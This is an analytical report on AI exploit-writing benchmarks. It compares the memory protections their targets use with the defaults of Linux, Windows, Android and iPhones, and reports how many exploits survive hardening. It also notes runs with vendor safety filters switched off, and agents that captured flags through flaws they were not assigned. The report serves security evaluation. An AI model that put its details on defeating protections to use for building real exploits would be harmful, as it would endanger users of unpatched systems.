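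An exploit for a heap overflow in a system process could therefore work on most phones in use but fail on an iPhone 17. While both kinds of phone are common, a result against "an iPhone" or "an Android phone" is hard to interpret without knowing the chip, the system version and, on a Pixel, whether Advanced Protection Mode was on.

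## AI tests that switch protections off

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest tests of whether AI systems can build working exploits. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws: 520 in userspace programs (programs that run outside the kernel, such as the video tool FFmpeg), 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel. None of the targets are phones or Windows machines. The researchers ran their main experiment with standard protections off, then repeated the successful attempts with protections on.

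CyberBinGym, a smaller and later test, has the same two stages. The headline scores of both come from weakly protected targets, whereas tests such as ExploitBench and Anamnesis use default or fully protected builds.

### What counts as success in ExploitGym

Each attempt involves an agent, which is an AI model combined with software that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent receives the flawed program's source code and build instructions, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into a working exploit.

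The agent attacks a copy of the program in a separate container or, for kernel tasks, a virtual machine. The target holds a secret string, called a flag, which the agent can obtain only by running code it has no permission to run, and it gets no credit for only crashing the target.

Agents often captured the flag by exploiting a flaw other than the one assigned. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the assigned flaw for 157 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the assigned flaw for 120. Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the assigned flaw as successes, and they use AI judges to check the record of each run. Of the 58 runs that human experts had labelled, one judge agreed with the experts on all of them and the other on 56.

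The set-up helps the agent in two ways. The agent can reset the target after a crash, so a wrong guess at an address wastes only time. The companies' safety filters were also off, under access programs for approved security researchers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

### The protections that ExploitGym can vary

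| Target | Tasks | Protections an evaluator can switch on or off |
|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520 | ASLR together with PIE; stack canaries |
| V8 | 185 | ASLR; the V8 heap sandbox |
| Linux kernel | 193 | Kernel address randomization; a ban on user namespaces for ordinary users |

The heap sandbox limits what an attacker gains from corrupting a JavaScript object. With it on, objects in V8's heap hold positions in a table instead of raw memory addresses, so a corrupted object doesn't directly give access to the rest of the process. V8 turned the sandbox on by default in 2024, and Wang and colleagues included only flaws reported after that.

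Most of the userspace flaws come from *CyberGym*, an earlier collection of 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects. *CyberGym* relies on OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, which builds programs with sanitizers. These are extra checks that stop a program at its first memory error. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the programs without sanitizers. This did not make the targets weaker than real software, because developers use sanitizers for testing and rarely include them in released programs.

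Turning off ASLR, PIE and canaries makes the targets weaker. In a baseline run, the program and its libraries are at the same addresses every time, and the agent can read those addresses from its copy of the compiled program, so it doesn't need a second flaw to leak an address.

The protected setting may also be weaker than a distribution's default. Wang and colleagues give `-fstack-protector` as the compiler option for canaries. If they mean GCC's original option, their canaries protect fewer functions than the strong variant that the main distributions use for their packages. They also don't report how many address bits were random on the servers that ran the tests, so readers can't tell whether a small library had 28 random bits or 32.

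With protections off, a kernel target lets ordinary users create user namespaces, as Debian and Fedora normally do, but its fixed kernel address differs from those distributions. With protections on, ordinary users can't create namespaces, so some flaws may be unreachable because the faulty code runs only inside one. Failure on such a task would show that the setting blocked access to the flaw, and would be weak evidence of the agent's skill at exploiting it.

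The settings don't include RELRO, FORTIFY_SOURCE or shadow stacks. Unless rebuilding a program changed them by accident, they were the same in the baseline and protected runs, so comparing the runs doesn't measure their effect. The state of RELRO and FORTIFY_SOURCE presumably depends on the compiler in each task's container image. Shadow stacks are very probably off, since glibc doesn't enable them by default.

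The V8 tasks also target V8's standalone command-line shell, not the full Chrome browser, so a successful exploit has not escaped the sandbox that Chrome puts around the process handling a web page. Wang and colleagues mention this outer sandbox in describing one task but don't list it as a setting.

### How many exploits survived

With protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Wang and colleagues then re-ran each agent's successful tasks with the protections on. The table gives the number of successes with protections off and on.

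| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | Total | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four others combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 246 → 37 | 87 → 20 | 36 → 12 | 369 → 69 | 19% |

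The four others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.1.

The bottom row counts a task once for every agent that solved it. Wang and colleagues' figures for the overlap between agents imply that the 369 baseline successes came from 190 different tasks. The 69 successes in the protected runs came from between 50 and 69 different tasks. The lower bound is the sum of the best agent's results in each domain (25, 17 and 8).

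Stronger agents lost a smaller share of their exploits, which matters for reading later, much higher scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on that model's launch, gives it 42.4% on ExploitGym, and the security vendor Penligent cites OpenAI's figure of 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a longer run configuration. Where such a score comes from unprotected targets, multiplying it by the overall survival rate of 19% could give far too low an estimate for protected ones, because the rate ranged from 0% to 29% among models tested in the same month and a newer model could keep far more than 19% of its exploits. AI companies use the benchmark in their own assessments. Anthropic included it in its evaluation suite, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the Berkeley centre that led the project.

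The kernel had the highest survival rate, 33%, though on only 36 attempts. An agent in ExploitGym gets a fresh virtual machine for each connection, so it can keep guessing the kernel's address even if wrong guesses crash the machine.

In V8, the two strongest agents, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, kept 45% and 11% of their exploits, respectively. One reason for caution is that some of the V8 tasks are flaws in the heap sandbox itself, and turning on the sandbox may do less against them. Wang and colleagues don't report separate survival figures for those tasks.

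In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line input that caused only a harmless error in the normal build. With protections off, it took 71 minutes to produce an exploit that captured the flag. With ASLR and the sandbox on, it could not exploit the flaw.

The published results have the listed protections either all off or all on. The benchmark lets an evaluator switch each one separately, but without such runs nobody can tell how much of the drop in userspace came from canaries and how much from ASLR with PIE.

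### CyberBinGym

CyberBinGym tests what an attacker can do without source code. When a developer fixes a flaw, users receive the fix as a compiled update, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Users who haven't installed the update are then at risk.

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real flaws in 53 open-source projects. The agent receives the flawed program and the fixed one, both without the names and debugging information that help people read compiled code, and gets no description of the flaw. The agent has a nominal limit of 1,000 calls to the model per task.

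The benchmark has separate scores for triggering the flaw and for exploiting the program. To trigger the flaw, the agent must produce an input that makes the old version fail but not the new one. To exploit the program, it must capture a flag from a running copy, and Wijayadi and colleagues then check by hand that it did not cheat.

| Agent | Triggered the flaw | Exploited the program |
|---|---|---|
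| Codex with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

These CyberBinGym scores aren't directly comparable with ExploitGym's, because agents in ExploitGym have more information, including the source code. Of the 41 flaws that appear in both benchmarks, agents captured the flag on 18 in ExploitGym and 9 in CyberBinGym, and all 9 were among the 18. The models, time limits and environments also differed, so the missing source code may not explain the whole gap, but a test's score clearly depends on more than the target's protections.

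### What were CyberBinGym's baseline protections?

Wijayadi and colleagues write that they compiled the tasks under "realistic deployment configurations" with the sanitizers removed. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the compiler options for these baseline programs, so readers have to infer which protections were enabled from other evidence.

In one task, Codex overflowed a buffer on the stack. The baseline program had no effective canary there, and its global offset table was writable. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the program with canaries, the same overflow crashed it. A partly writable table is normal for a Debian package, which gets only partial RELRO by default. The missing canary is harder to call "realistic", because all the main distributions compile their packages with strong canaries.

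The record covers only one of the 100 programs, and the others may have been built differently. The description "realistic" could also be accurate for some software in use. A program compiled by hand on Debian has no canaries and at most partial RELRO, and many companies run software built that way. But a reader who took "realistic" to mean the protections of an ordinary Linux package would probably overestimate how well the baseline targets are protected.

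### The rebuilt targets

Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, this time with stack canaries, PIE, full RELRO, non-executable stacks and FORTIFY_SOURCE. Codex exploited 2 of the 20 rebuilt programs. Unlike the protections in ExploitGym's protected run, these include nearly all the compiler protections that a distribution applies to its packages. Wijayadi and colleagues don't give the FORTIFY_SOURCE level or the canary variant.

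In one of the two surviving cases, the target printed diagnostic messages that contained memory addresses, which weakened ASLR even though it was on. The exploit might have failed against a service that doesn't show users such messages.

Other details suggest that the protections weren't the only cause of the fall from 20 to 2. Codex also triggered the flaw on fewer programs, 15 instead of 18, although the protections are designed to stop an attacker from gaining control after a memory error, not to remove the error. Its average time per task fell from 3.05 hours to 2.49, and its average number of model calls fell from 404 to 335, far below the limit of 1,000. Codex may have given up sooner on programs because they were protected, or it may have taken less productive routes on the second attempt. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that the difference includes variation in the agent's search and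 failures to deliver the exploit to the service, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hardening.

### How often a plain repeat fails

AI agents behave differently from run to run, so one that exploits a program once may fail on a second attempt against the same target. Wijayadi and colleagues measured this by having Codex attempt each of 20 tasks three times, with nothing changed between attempts.

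| Attempts per task | Average share of tasks exploited at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% |

These averages are enough to work out how the successes were spread across tasks. Three attempts at each of 20 tasks make 60 runs, and 11.7% of 60 is 7 successful runs. Codex exploited 25% of the 20 tasks at least once, which is 5 tasks. For the two-attempt rate to be 20%, it must have exploited three of those tasks once, two twice and none three times.

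For each of its 7 successful runs, Codex made two other attempts at the same task. Counted run by run, that gives 14 other attempts, of which 4 succeeded. After one success, Codex therefore had about a 29% chance of succeeding again on an unchanged target.

At that rate, Codex would have repeated only about 6 of its 20 exploits if Wijayadi and colleagues had re-run the tasks without adding protections. It repeated 2 against the rebuilt programs. The protections probably did stop some exploits, because 20 repeats with a 29% chance of success each would produce two or fewer successes only about 5% of the time. But it is fairer to compare the 2 successes with about 6 than with 20. The 29% rate is a rough estimate, since it comes from five tasks that may have been harder or easier than the 20 in the hardening experiment.

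ExploitGym's protected run has the same weakness, because Wang and colleagues made a single attempt at each task under each setting and don't report how many of the baseline successes an agent can repeat with protections still off. The 29% from CyberBinGym can't be applied to ExploitGym, whose agents know where the flaw is and have an input that triggers it, which probably makes their results more repeatable.

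ExploitGym's results may vary too. In their main results, Wang and colleagues give Mythos Preview 157 successes in two hours. They also ran it with a limit of six hours per task, and report in a blog post on the benchmark that its successes rose from 127 after two hours to 204 after six. They don't explain why the two-hour figures differ. If the two experiments had the same set-up, at least 30 tasks changed outcome without any change of target.

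### Exploits that nobody tried with protections on

Both research teams re-ran only the tasks that an agent had already solved. Mythos Preview failed on 741 of the ExploitGym tasks in the baseline run, and nobody re-ran those tasks with protections on. If results vary between attempts, an agent that failed to exploit an unprotected program could still exploit the protected version in a later run.

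Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whether or not a protection is on. The agent solves about 50 tasks in the baseline run. The evaluator then turns on the protection and re-runs only those 50, and the agent solves about 25. The protection appears to have stopped half of the exploits. If the evaluator had re-run all 100 tasks, the agent would have solved about 50 again, and the results would have shown no effect.

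Real protections have an effect, but the same arithmetic applies, so the protected counts of 45 for Mythos Preview and 2 for Codex are likely lower than a full protected run would give. The survival rates also make the protections look more effective than they were.

ExploitGym's protected run also left out exploits of flaws other than the assigned one. The seven agents captured 206 flags this way, but these didn't count as successes, so they weren't included when Wang and colleagues re-ran the successful tasks. Such exploits matter as much as exploits of the assigned flaw when judging how dangerous a model is.

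The two-hour limit probably further reduces the number of tasks solved with protections on. Getting past a protection usually takes extra work, and even without protections Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks at six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within about 30 minutes, so a longer limit would have made little difference to its results.

A better experiment would run every task several times with protections off and several times with them on, but cost is one obstacle. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, so one pass over all 898 tasks would cost roughly $31,000, and three passes under each setting would cost six times as much. A cheaper version would re-run only the earlier successes, both with protections off and with them on. The run with protections off would show how many successes the agent loses to chance.

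A low score on ExploitGym is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of its 898 flaws can be exploited. Agents had exploited 239 of them in at least one run, including the six-hour experiments. Some of the rest may allow nothing worse than a crash, even with protections off. This is a reason to read the results as counts of exploits rather than as percentages.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

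Cybench and NYU CTF Bench, which predate ExploitGym, use challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants attack deliberately flawed systems to obtain a flag. Wang and colleagues list 40 tasks for Cybench and 200 for NYU CTF Bench, and say such challenges involve artificial flaws in relatively small programs.

Neither benchmark is likely to use the same protections in every challenge. Challenge designers choose protections to suit the technique that contestants are supposed to practise. A challenge about overwriting return addresses may have no stack canaries, while one about leaking addresses needs ASLR on. Many challenges concern cryptography or websites, where these protections don't affect the result.

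A total score on either benchmark therefore can't show how well a model does against protected programs. To find that out, an evaluator would have to pick out the binary-exploitation challenges, which involve attacking a compiled program, and list the protections each one uses.

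## AI tests on default or fully protected builds

ExploitBench, a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, keeps on the protections that ExploitGym's main run turned off. Its targets match V8's default but lack the outer defenses of a whole browser. The hardest target in Sean Heelan's Anamnesis tests has more protections than any major Linux distribution turns on by default. One smaller study covers a single Linux kernel flaw on a system much like an ordinary distribution. Another covers 28 competition challenges, but the researchers describe their protections only in general terms.

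### How ExploitBench works

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine AI models on the same 41 known flaws in V8. For each flaw, the agent gets a short description, V8's source code and the patch that fixed it. Unlike ExploitGym's agents, it doesn't get an input that triggers the flaw. An attacker is in a similar position after a fix comes out, when some users haven't updated yet.

Lee and Brumley split building an exploit into 16 steps, each with an automatic check, so the scores don't depend on an AI judge. An agent has 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one action, such as running a command. It gets three runs at each flaw and receives credit for any step it completes in at least one run.

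Most of ExploitBench's checks on the later steps run the agent's submission three times, each with a different memory layout, and the submission must pass all three. A lucky guess at an address can be enough in ExploitGym, where the agent can reset the target and try again, but it rarely earns credit in ExploitBench. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed address, and none earned credit for it. Some of those addresses were obvious placeholders.

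The table groups the 16 steps into levels. For each model and level, it shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model completed at least one step. All models ran with the same simple supporting software.

| Level | Steps | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
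| Control memory inside V8's heap sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Learn addresses or control memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirect the program to a chosen address | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run code of the agent's choice | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, was the only model to run its own code in these conditions. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 completed every step except the last. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool, it completed the last step too, in a run that cost $17.80. No other publicly available model got that far in any of their experiments.

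These results count the best of three runs per flaw. On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it succeeded in a median of two runs out of three, so a single run per flaw would have given roughly 12 successes. Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym figures come from one attempt per task, so they are lower than best-of-three figures would be.

### What the heap sandbox stopped

The heap sandbox isolates the memory that holds JavaScript objects, so an attacker who corrupts an object must still escape the sandbox to reach the rest of the process. The third level in the table is reached inside the sandbox and the fourth outside it, so the drop between them roughly measures what the sandbox stops. Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and escaped it on 21 of them (60%). Five of the eight public models gained some control inside it, on a total of 54 flaws if each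 model's flaws are counted separately, and escaped it on 2 of those.

Lee and Brumley estimate Mythos Preview's chance of getting from the third level to the fourth at close to 1, but they calculate it from the 21 flaws on which it had already reached the fourth level. Their table supports a figure of 60%.

The sandbox and ASLR both make the fourth level harder, since some of its steps require the agent to learn addresses that ASLR has randomized. ExploitBench has no run with either protection off, so its results can't separate their effects. In ExploitGym's V8 tests, turning on both protections together cut Mythos Preview's exploits from 38 to 17.

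The public models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. They rarely caused even a crash using flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which turns JavaScript into machine code while a page runs. Mythos Preview exploited both types. A test with more compiler flaws would have made the public models look weaker against the same protections.

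Lee and Brumley doubt that a bigger budget would have helped the public models, because the failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. Mythos Preview's runs already cost about $204 each on average, or $25,000 for three runs at each of the 41 flaws.

### An engine's default and a browser's

Lee and Brumley have agents attack default release builds of V8 with the heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries on. They describe this as the same configuration "as found in real life", which is accurate for V8 itself. But the target is V8's command-line shell, as in ExploitGym, without the process sandbox that Chrome puts around the engine.

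The process sandbox restricts what the process handling a web page may ask the operating system to do, so an attacker who runs code inside that process normally can't open the user's files or start other programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) compares ExploitBench's top step to taking control of one browser tab. To take over the computer, the attacker needs another exploit that escapes the sandbox.

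Anthropic reports in *Frontier Red Team* that its model Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. This is a single case, so it gives no success rate to compare with ExploitBench's.

Anthropic's browser test uses less protected targets than ExploitBench. The test, reported in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, gave models known crashes in Firefox 147 and a shell containing Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's process sandbox or some of its other defenses. Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 runs (98%), and Claude Opus 5 in 131. Mythos 5.1 can therefore nearly always exploit these flaws in the engine alone, but ordinary Firefox users are also protected by the sandbox.

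### ExploitBench scores since May 2026

The public leaderboard soon showed higher counts than the paper. By 22 May, according to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview had run its own code by exploiting 21 of the 41 flaws. That count includes a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. GPT-5.5's count had risen to two, still only with OpenAI's tool. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives average scores of 9.90 steps out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5.

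Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the leaderboard, plots the average share of the 16 steps completed. This average is easy to misread, because a model that completed the first three levels on every flaw would have 9 of the 16 steps, or 56%, without ever escaping the heap sandbox. The number of flaws on which a model ran its own code is a better guide to what it could do to a protected engine.

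Both large developers have since published much higher scores from their own runs. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each flaw, and the model ran its own code in 222 of the 410 runs (54%). Mythos Preview's rate in the paper was probably around 30%, based on its median of two successes in three runs on 18 flaws. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for the test and warns that the results may not be comparable with the leaderboard.

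OpenAI reports a perfect score on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without the safeguards that customers get. Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, even though ExploitBench's targets have more protection than those in ExploitGym's main experiment. One likely reason is the choice of flaws. Google offers a $10,000 bounty for the first working exploit of each flaw in ExploitBench, and public write-ups exist for some of them, whereas many of ExploitGym's 898 flaws may allow nothing worse than a crash. Astra's higher score on ExploitBench therefore doesn't mean that protections make no difference to it.

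The write-ups also discuss whether models had seen solutions in training. Changing the memory layout between runs stops a model from reusing a memorised address, but it could still use a memorised method. Lee and Brumley saw models use general techniques from their training but did not see them copy known exploits. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

OpenAI was also concerned about memorisation and built a new version of the test from flaws reported between June and August 2026. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it. Memorisation could explain the fall from 100%, but recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the two scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

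Testing current products also avoids old flaws. Irregular gives the model a goal on off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no suggested route. Astra succeeded on 63% of the tasks rated easy and 30% of those rated medium, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These targets have whatever protections their makers ship, so they are closer to real use than a V8 shell. Those protections vary, so the percentages don't apply to any one hardening profile.

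### Anamnesis: adding protections to a small target

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 try to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, in six scenarios. The tests avoid the memorisation problem because the flaw was new. Heelan's own AI agent had found it, and there were no public exploits for it.

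The scenarios differed in their protections and in what the exploit had to do, such as start a command shell, write a file or connect to an outside server. Some also forbade shortcuts such as fixed offsets in the exploit. Heelan ran each agent ten times and limited each run to 30 million tokens (the units of text that models process). A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they built more than 40 different exploits, and most scenarios took less than an hour. The hardest scenario took longer than the standard budget allowed. The table compares its protections with those of a program from an official Ubuntu 26.04 package.

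| Protection | Hardest Anamnesis scenario | Ubuntu 26.04 package |
|---|---|---|
| ASLR | On | On |
| Non-executable memory | On | On |
| RELRO | Full | Full for programs, partial for libraries |
| Fine-grained check on indirect calls | On for QuickJS itself | Off |
| Hardware shadow stack | On | Built in but not enforced |
| Filter that stops the program from starting a shell | On | Only if the developer adds one |

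Heelan also removed all of QuickJS's own functions for accessing files and the operating system. The agent still had to write specified text to a specified file. One GPT-5.2 run succeeded in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens at a cost of about $50. Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so the total cost was nearer $150.

This target has three protections that an ordinary Linux default lacks: the check on indirect calls, the shadow stack and the filter. An AI system that succeeds against it could probably also exploit the same flaw in a standard Ubuntu package of QuickJS, which would have fewer protections. Success against QuickJS doesn't imply success against other programs. Heelan points out that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox have at least ten times as much code as QuickJS and are at least ten times as complex.

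According to Heelan, the agents' exploits relied on known weaknesses in the protections and on gaps in how real systems apply them, as human developers' exploits usually do, and did not defeat the protections in general. For instance, the check on indirect calls covered only QuickJS, and the exploit for the hardest scenario worked through the C library.

A scenario counts as "solved" here if at least one run succeeded. An agent with a 20% chance of success in each run would have an 89% chance of solving a scenario in ten runs. The results therefore show what is possible for someone who can pay for repeated attempts, not how often a single attempt succeeds against each added protection.

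Repeated attempts are realistic for this kind of attack because an attacker can download the same software and practise on it until the exploit works. Heelan is more cautious about later stages of an intrusion, such as moving through a company's network, where a wrong action can alert the defenders and end the attempt.

### Failing to learn an address

Heelan argues that tests based on capture-the-flag challenges reveal little about attacks on new flaws in hard targets. Such challenges can still show at which stage agents get stuck. Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama examined this for 28 challenges in *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. All 28 came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so that data was unlikely to include published solutions.

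One study tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts per challenge. Two experts read the records of the failed runs and identified the last stage the agent had completed in each.

| Result, out of 28 challenges | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Learned an address at run time | 15 | 18 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 | 16 |

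The agents found the flaw but failed to solve the challenge 26 times. In 20 of those cases, they had not learned a memory address. In one, Codex gained control of a function pointer in a QuickJS program built with PIE but had no valid address to put in it. Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that ASLR and PIE are still effective barriers against AI agents.

The paper doesn't describe the targets' protections in enough detail to compare them with an operating system's defaults. It discusses ASLR as a general feature of the challenges and mentions PIE for one program, but it doesn't list the protections on each target. These probably vary, since the challenges came from 11 competitions with different designers. There was also no run with ASLR off, so it's unclear how many of the 20 failures ASLR caused. Some may have had another cause, because some agents damaged the program's heap when they triggered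 the flaw, and that alone can stop them from learning an address.

Randomized addresses seem to have delayed these agents more than they stopped them. With two hours per attempt instead of one, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23. Doubling the limit turned 12 of the 29 original failures into successes, although Fujiwara and colleagues write that the barriers hold even with a longer time limit. In another experiment, on eight of the hardest challenges, giving agents the records of their own failed attempts raised the success rate per attempt from 2% to 26%.

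Neither agent solved any of the three JavaScript engine challenges within the original limit, although GPT-5.2 had solved every scenario in Heelan's Anamnesis tests. Heelan's agents had more attempts and a larger budget, and they worked on a different flaw. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### A kernel exploit that needed a human expert

Google's kernelCTF programme pays researchers for working exploits of the Linux kernel. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (October 2026), Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe a flaw they found with AI help that earned a $10,000 reward from the programme. The flaw was in the part of the kernel that combines several network connections into one, and it went unnoticed for more than four years because it appears only when two operations happen at almost the same moment.

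The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, worked out the cause of the original crash in several hours without human help. It then tried to build an exploit, but a kernel check kept stopping it. After two days of failed attempts, a human expert found a way forward using an unrelated part of the kernel. The researchers also had to tell the agent how the kernel allocated memory, because it kept trying published methods that didn't fit. With that help, it completed the exploit.

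The exploit worked on a modern Linux distribution with three protections on:

- kernel address randomization
- SMEP and SMAP, processor features that stop the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory or using its data by accident
- extra checks in the kernel's memory allocator

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that exploiting complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps. They contrast this with FreeBSD, which has weaker default protections and which an AI system had exploited without human help.

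Their evidence is one exploit by one model, in a paper that is mainly about finding flaws. Other results suggest that it is too broad to conclude that current models need an expert. GPT-5.5 exploited eight kernel flaws in ExploitGym's protected run without human help, and Fujiwara and colleagues' agents solved three and four of their six kernel challenges. Opus 4.6 was also well behind the strongest models by the time the paper came out. The case better supports the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 could fail to exploit a difficult flaw on a protected kernel without expert help.

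The target had roughly the protections of an ordinary distribution, with one likely exception. Both the flaw and the expert's solution involve changing network settings, which normally requires administrator rights. An ordinary user would probably have needed a user namespace to get those rights. Current Ubuntu restricts namespaces, so the same exploit might fail there even if the kernel still had the flaw.

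## How far the tests fall short of current defaults

Almost all the AI tests described so far run on Linux. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ExploitGym leaves out Windows, iOS and Android, along with their applications. Two other papers from 2026 partly fill that gap.

Shehada and Qian (2026) tested Android in *Aftershock*. Their agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and started from public fixes for flaws in the Linux kernel, which Android uses. For each flaw, it tried to build an app that needs no special rights but takes full control of the device. The kernel ran with the protections of a production phone, including address randomization, a check on function pointers and Android's restrictions on what apps may do. Of 152 flaws screened as relevant to Android, the agent triggered 38 from an app and exploited 17. It then tried to adapt nine of those exploits to real phones, and 12 of 14 trials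 on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 succeeded.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 flaws in the Windows kernel. For each one, the agent had to write a randomly chosen value to a randomly chosen kernel address, a step that often allows an attacker to go on to gain administrator rights. The best agent succeeded on one flaw, or on eight when it was also given an example that triggers the flaw. On Linux, the same agent solved 14 of 25 tasks without such an example. These results don't show that Windows is better protected, because the Linux agents could read the kernel's source code while the Windows agents had only compiled drivers, and the tasks and tools also differed.

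### Tests and defaults side by side

The matrix below compares the tests with the defaults of current systems. It leaves out the Windows test because that test stops short of a full attack. "Partial" means a protection covers only some programs, calls or device models. A question mark means the evaluators don't report the setting, and "n/a" means the hardware lacks the feature. Where a test has a baseline run and a protected run, the cell gives the two settings in that order.

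The function pointer column includes Control Flow Guard, branch tracking, type checks and signed pointers. The return address column includes shadow stacks and signed return addresses.

| Target | Random addresses | Non-executable memory | Stack canaries | Check on function pointers | Check on return addresses | Memory tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tests* | | | | | | |
| ExploitGym, programs | Off / On | ? | Off / On | ? | ? | n/a |
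| ExploitGym, V8 | Off / On | ? | ? | ? | ? | n/a |
| ExploitGym, Linux kernel | Off / On | ? | ? | ? | Off | n/a |
| CyberBinGym | ? / On | ? / On | ? / On | ? | ? | n/a |
| ExploitBench | On | ? | On | ? | ? | n/a |
| Anamnesis, hardest scenario | On | On | ? | Partial | On | n/a |
| Aftershock, Android kernel | On | On | ? | On | ? | ? |
| *Defaults* | | | | | | |
| Ubuntu 26.04 package on x86 | On | On | On | Off | Off | n/a |
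| Ubuntu 26.04 kernel on x86 | On | On | On | Partial | Off | n/a |
| Windows 11, Microsoft's own programs | On | On | On | On | Partial | n/a |
| Android, system programs | On | On | Partial | Partial | Partial | Off |
| Android, Google's generic kernel | On | On | On | On | Partial | Off |
| iPhone with an A12 chip or later, Apple's own software | On | On | On | On | On | Partial |

Evaluators leave 19 of the 42 test cells unreported, and three more for the baseline run. Some of the missing values are easy to guess, such as the Linux programs almost certainly having no shadow stack.

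It is unclear whether CyberBinGym's baseline programs were position-independent. Wijayadi and colleagues note that old programs can need an environment as old as Ubuntu 16.04, and Ubuntu made position-independent executables (PIE) the default on 64-bit x86 only in version 16.10. A program compiled with Ubuntu 16.04's default settings would have its main code at a fixed address.

### Three kinds of gap

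ExploitGym's baseline turns off address randomization and stack canaries, which are on in almost every default in the matrix. It also turns off V8's heap sandbox. An evaluator can close this gap by changing a setting or recompiling the target, as ExploitGym and CyberBinGym did in their protected runs.

Some protections are missing from the tests and also off by default on many systems. Linux programs normally run without a shadow stack or any check on function pointers, so a Linux test without them matches Ubuntu's defaults. That test has weaker protection than Apple's own software on an iPhone, which signs both return addresses and function pointers. The match with Linux may not last, because Fedora plans to turn on shadow stacks in Fedora 46. An unchanged test target that resembles a Fedora package today would then be less protected than the real package.

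None of the tests in the matrix attacks an iPhone or an ordinary Windows program. Shehada and Qian's agent attacks the Android kernel from an app already on the phone, so their results don't cover attacks on Android's own programs, such as the code that opens messages. The closest evidence for iOS comes from Apple's internal team of human attackers.

Adding a new platform takes much more work than adding a new setting. For each Windows task, Jang and colleagues needed two virtual machines, one as the target and one to inspect the target's memory. They also needed tools for analysing drivers whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish.

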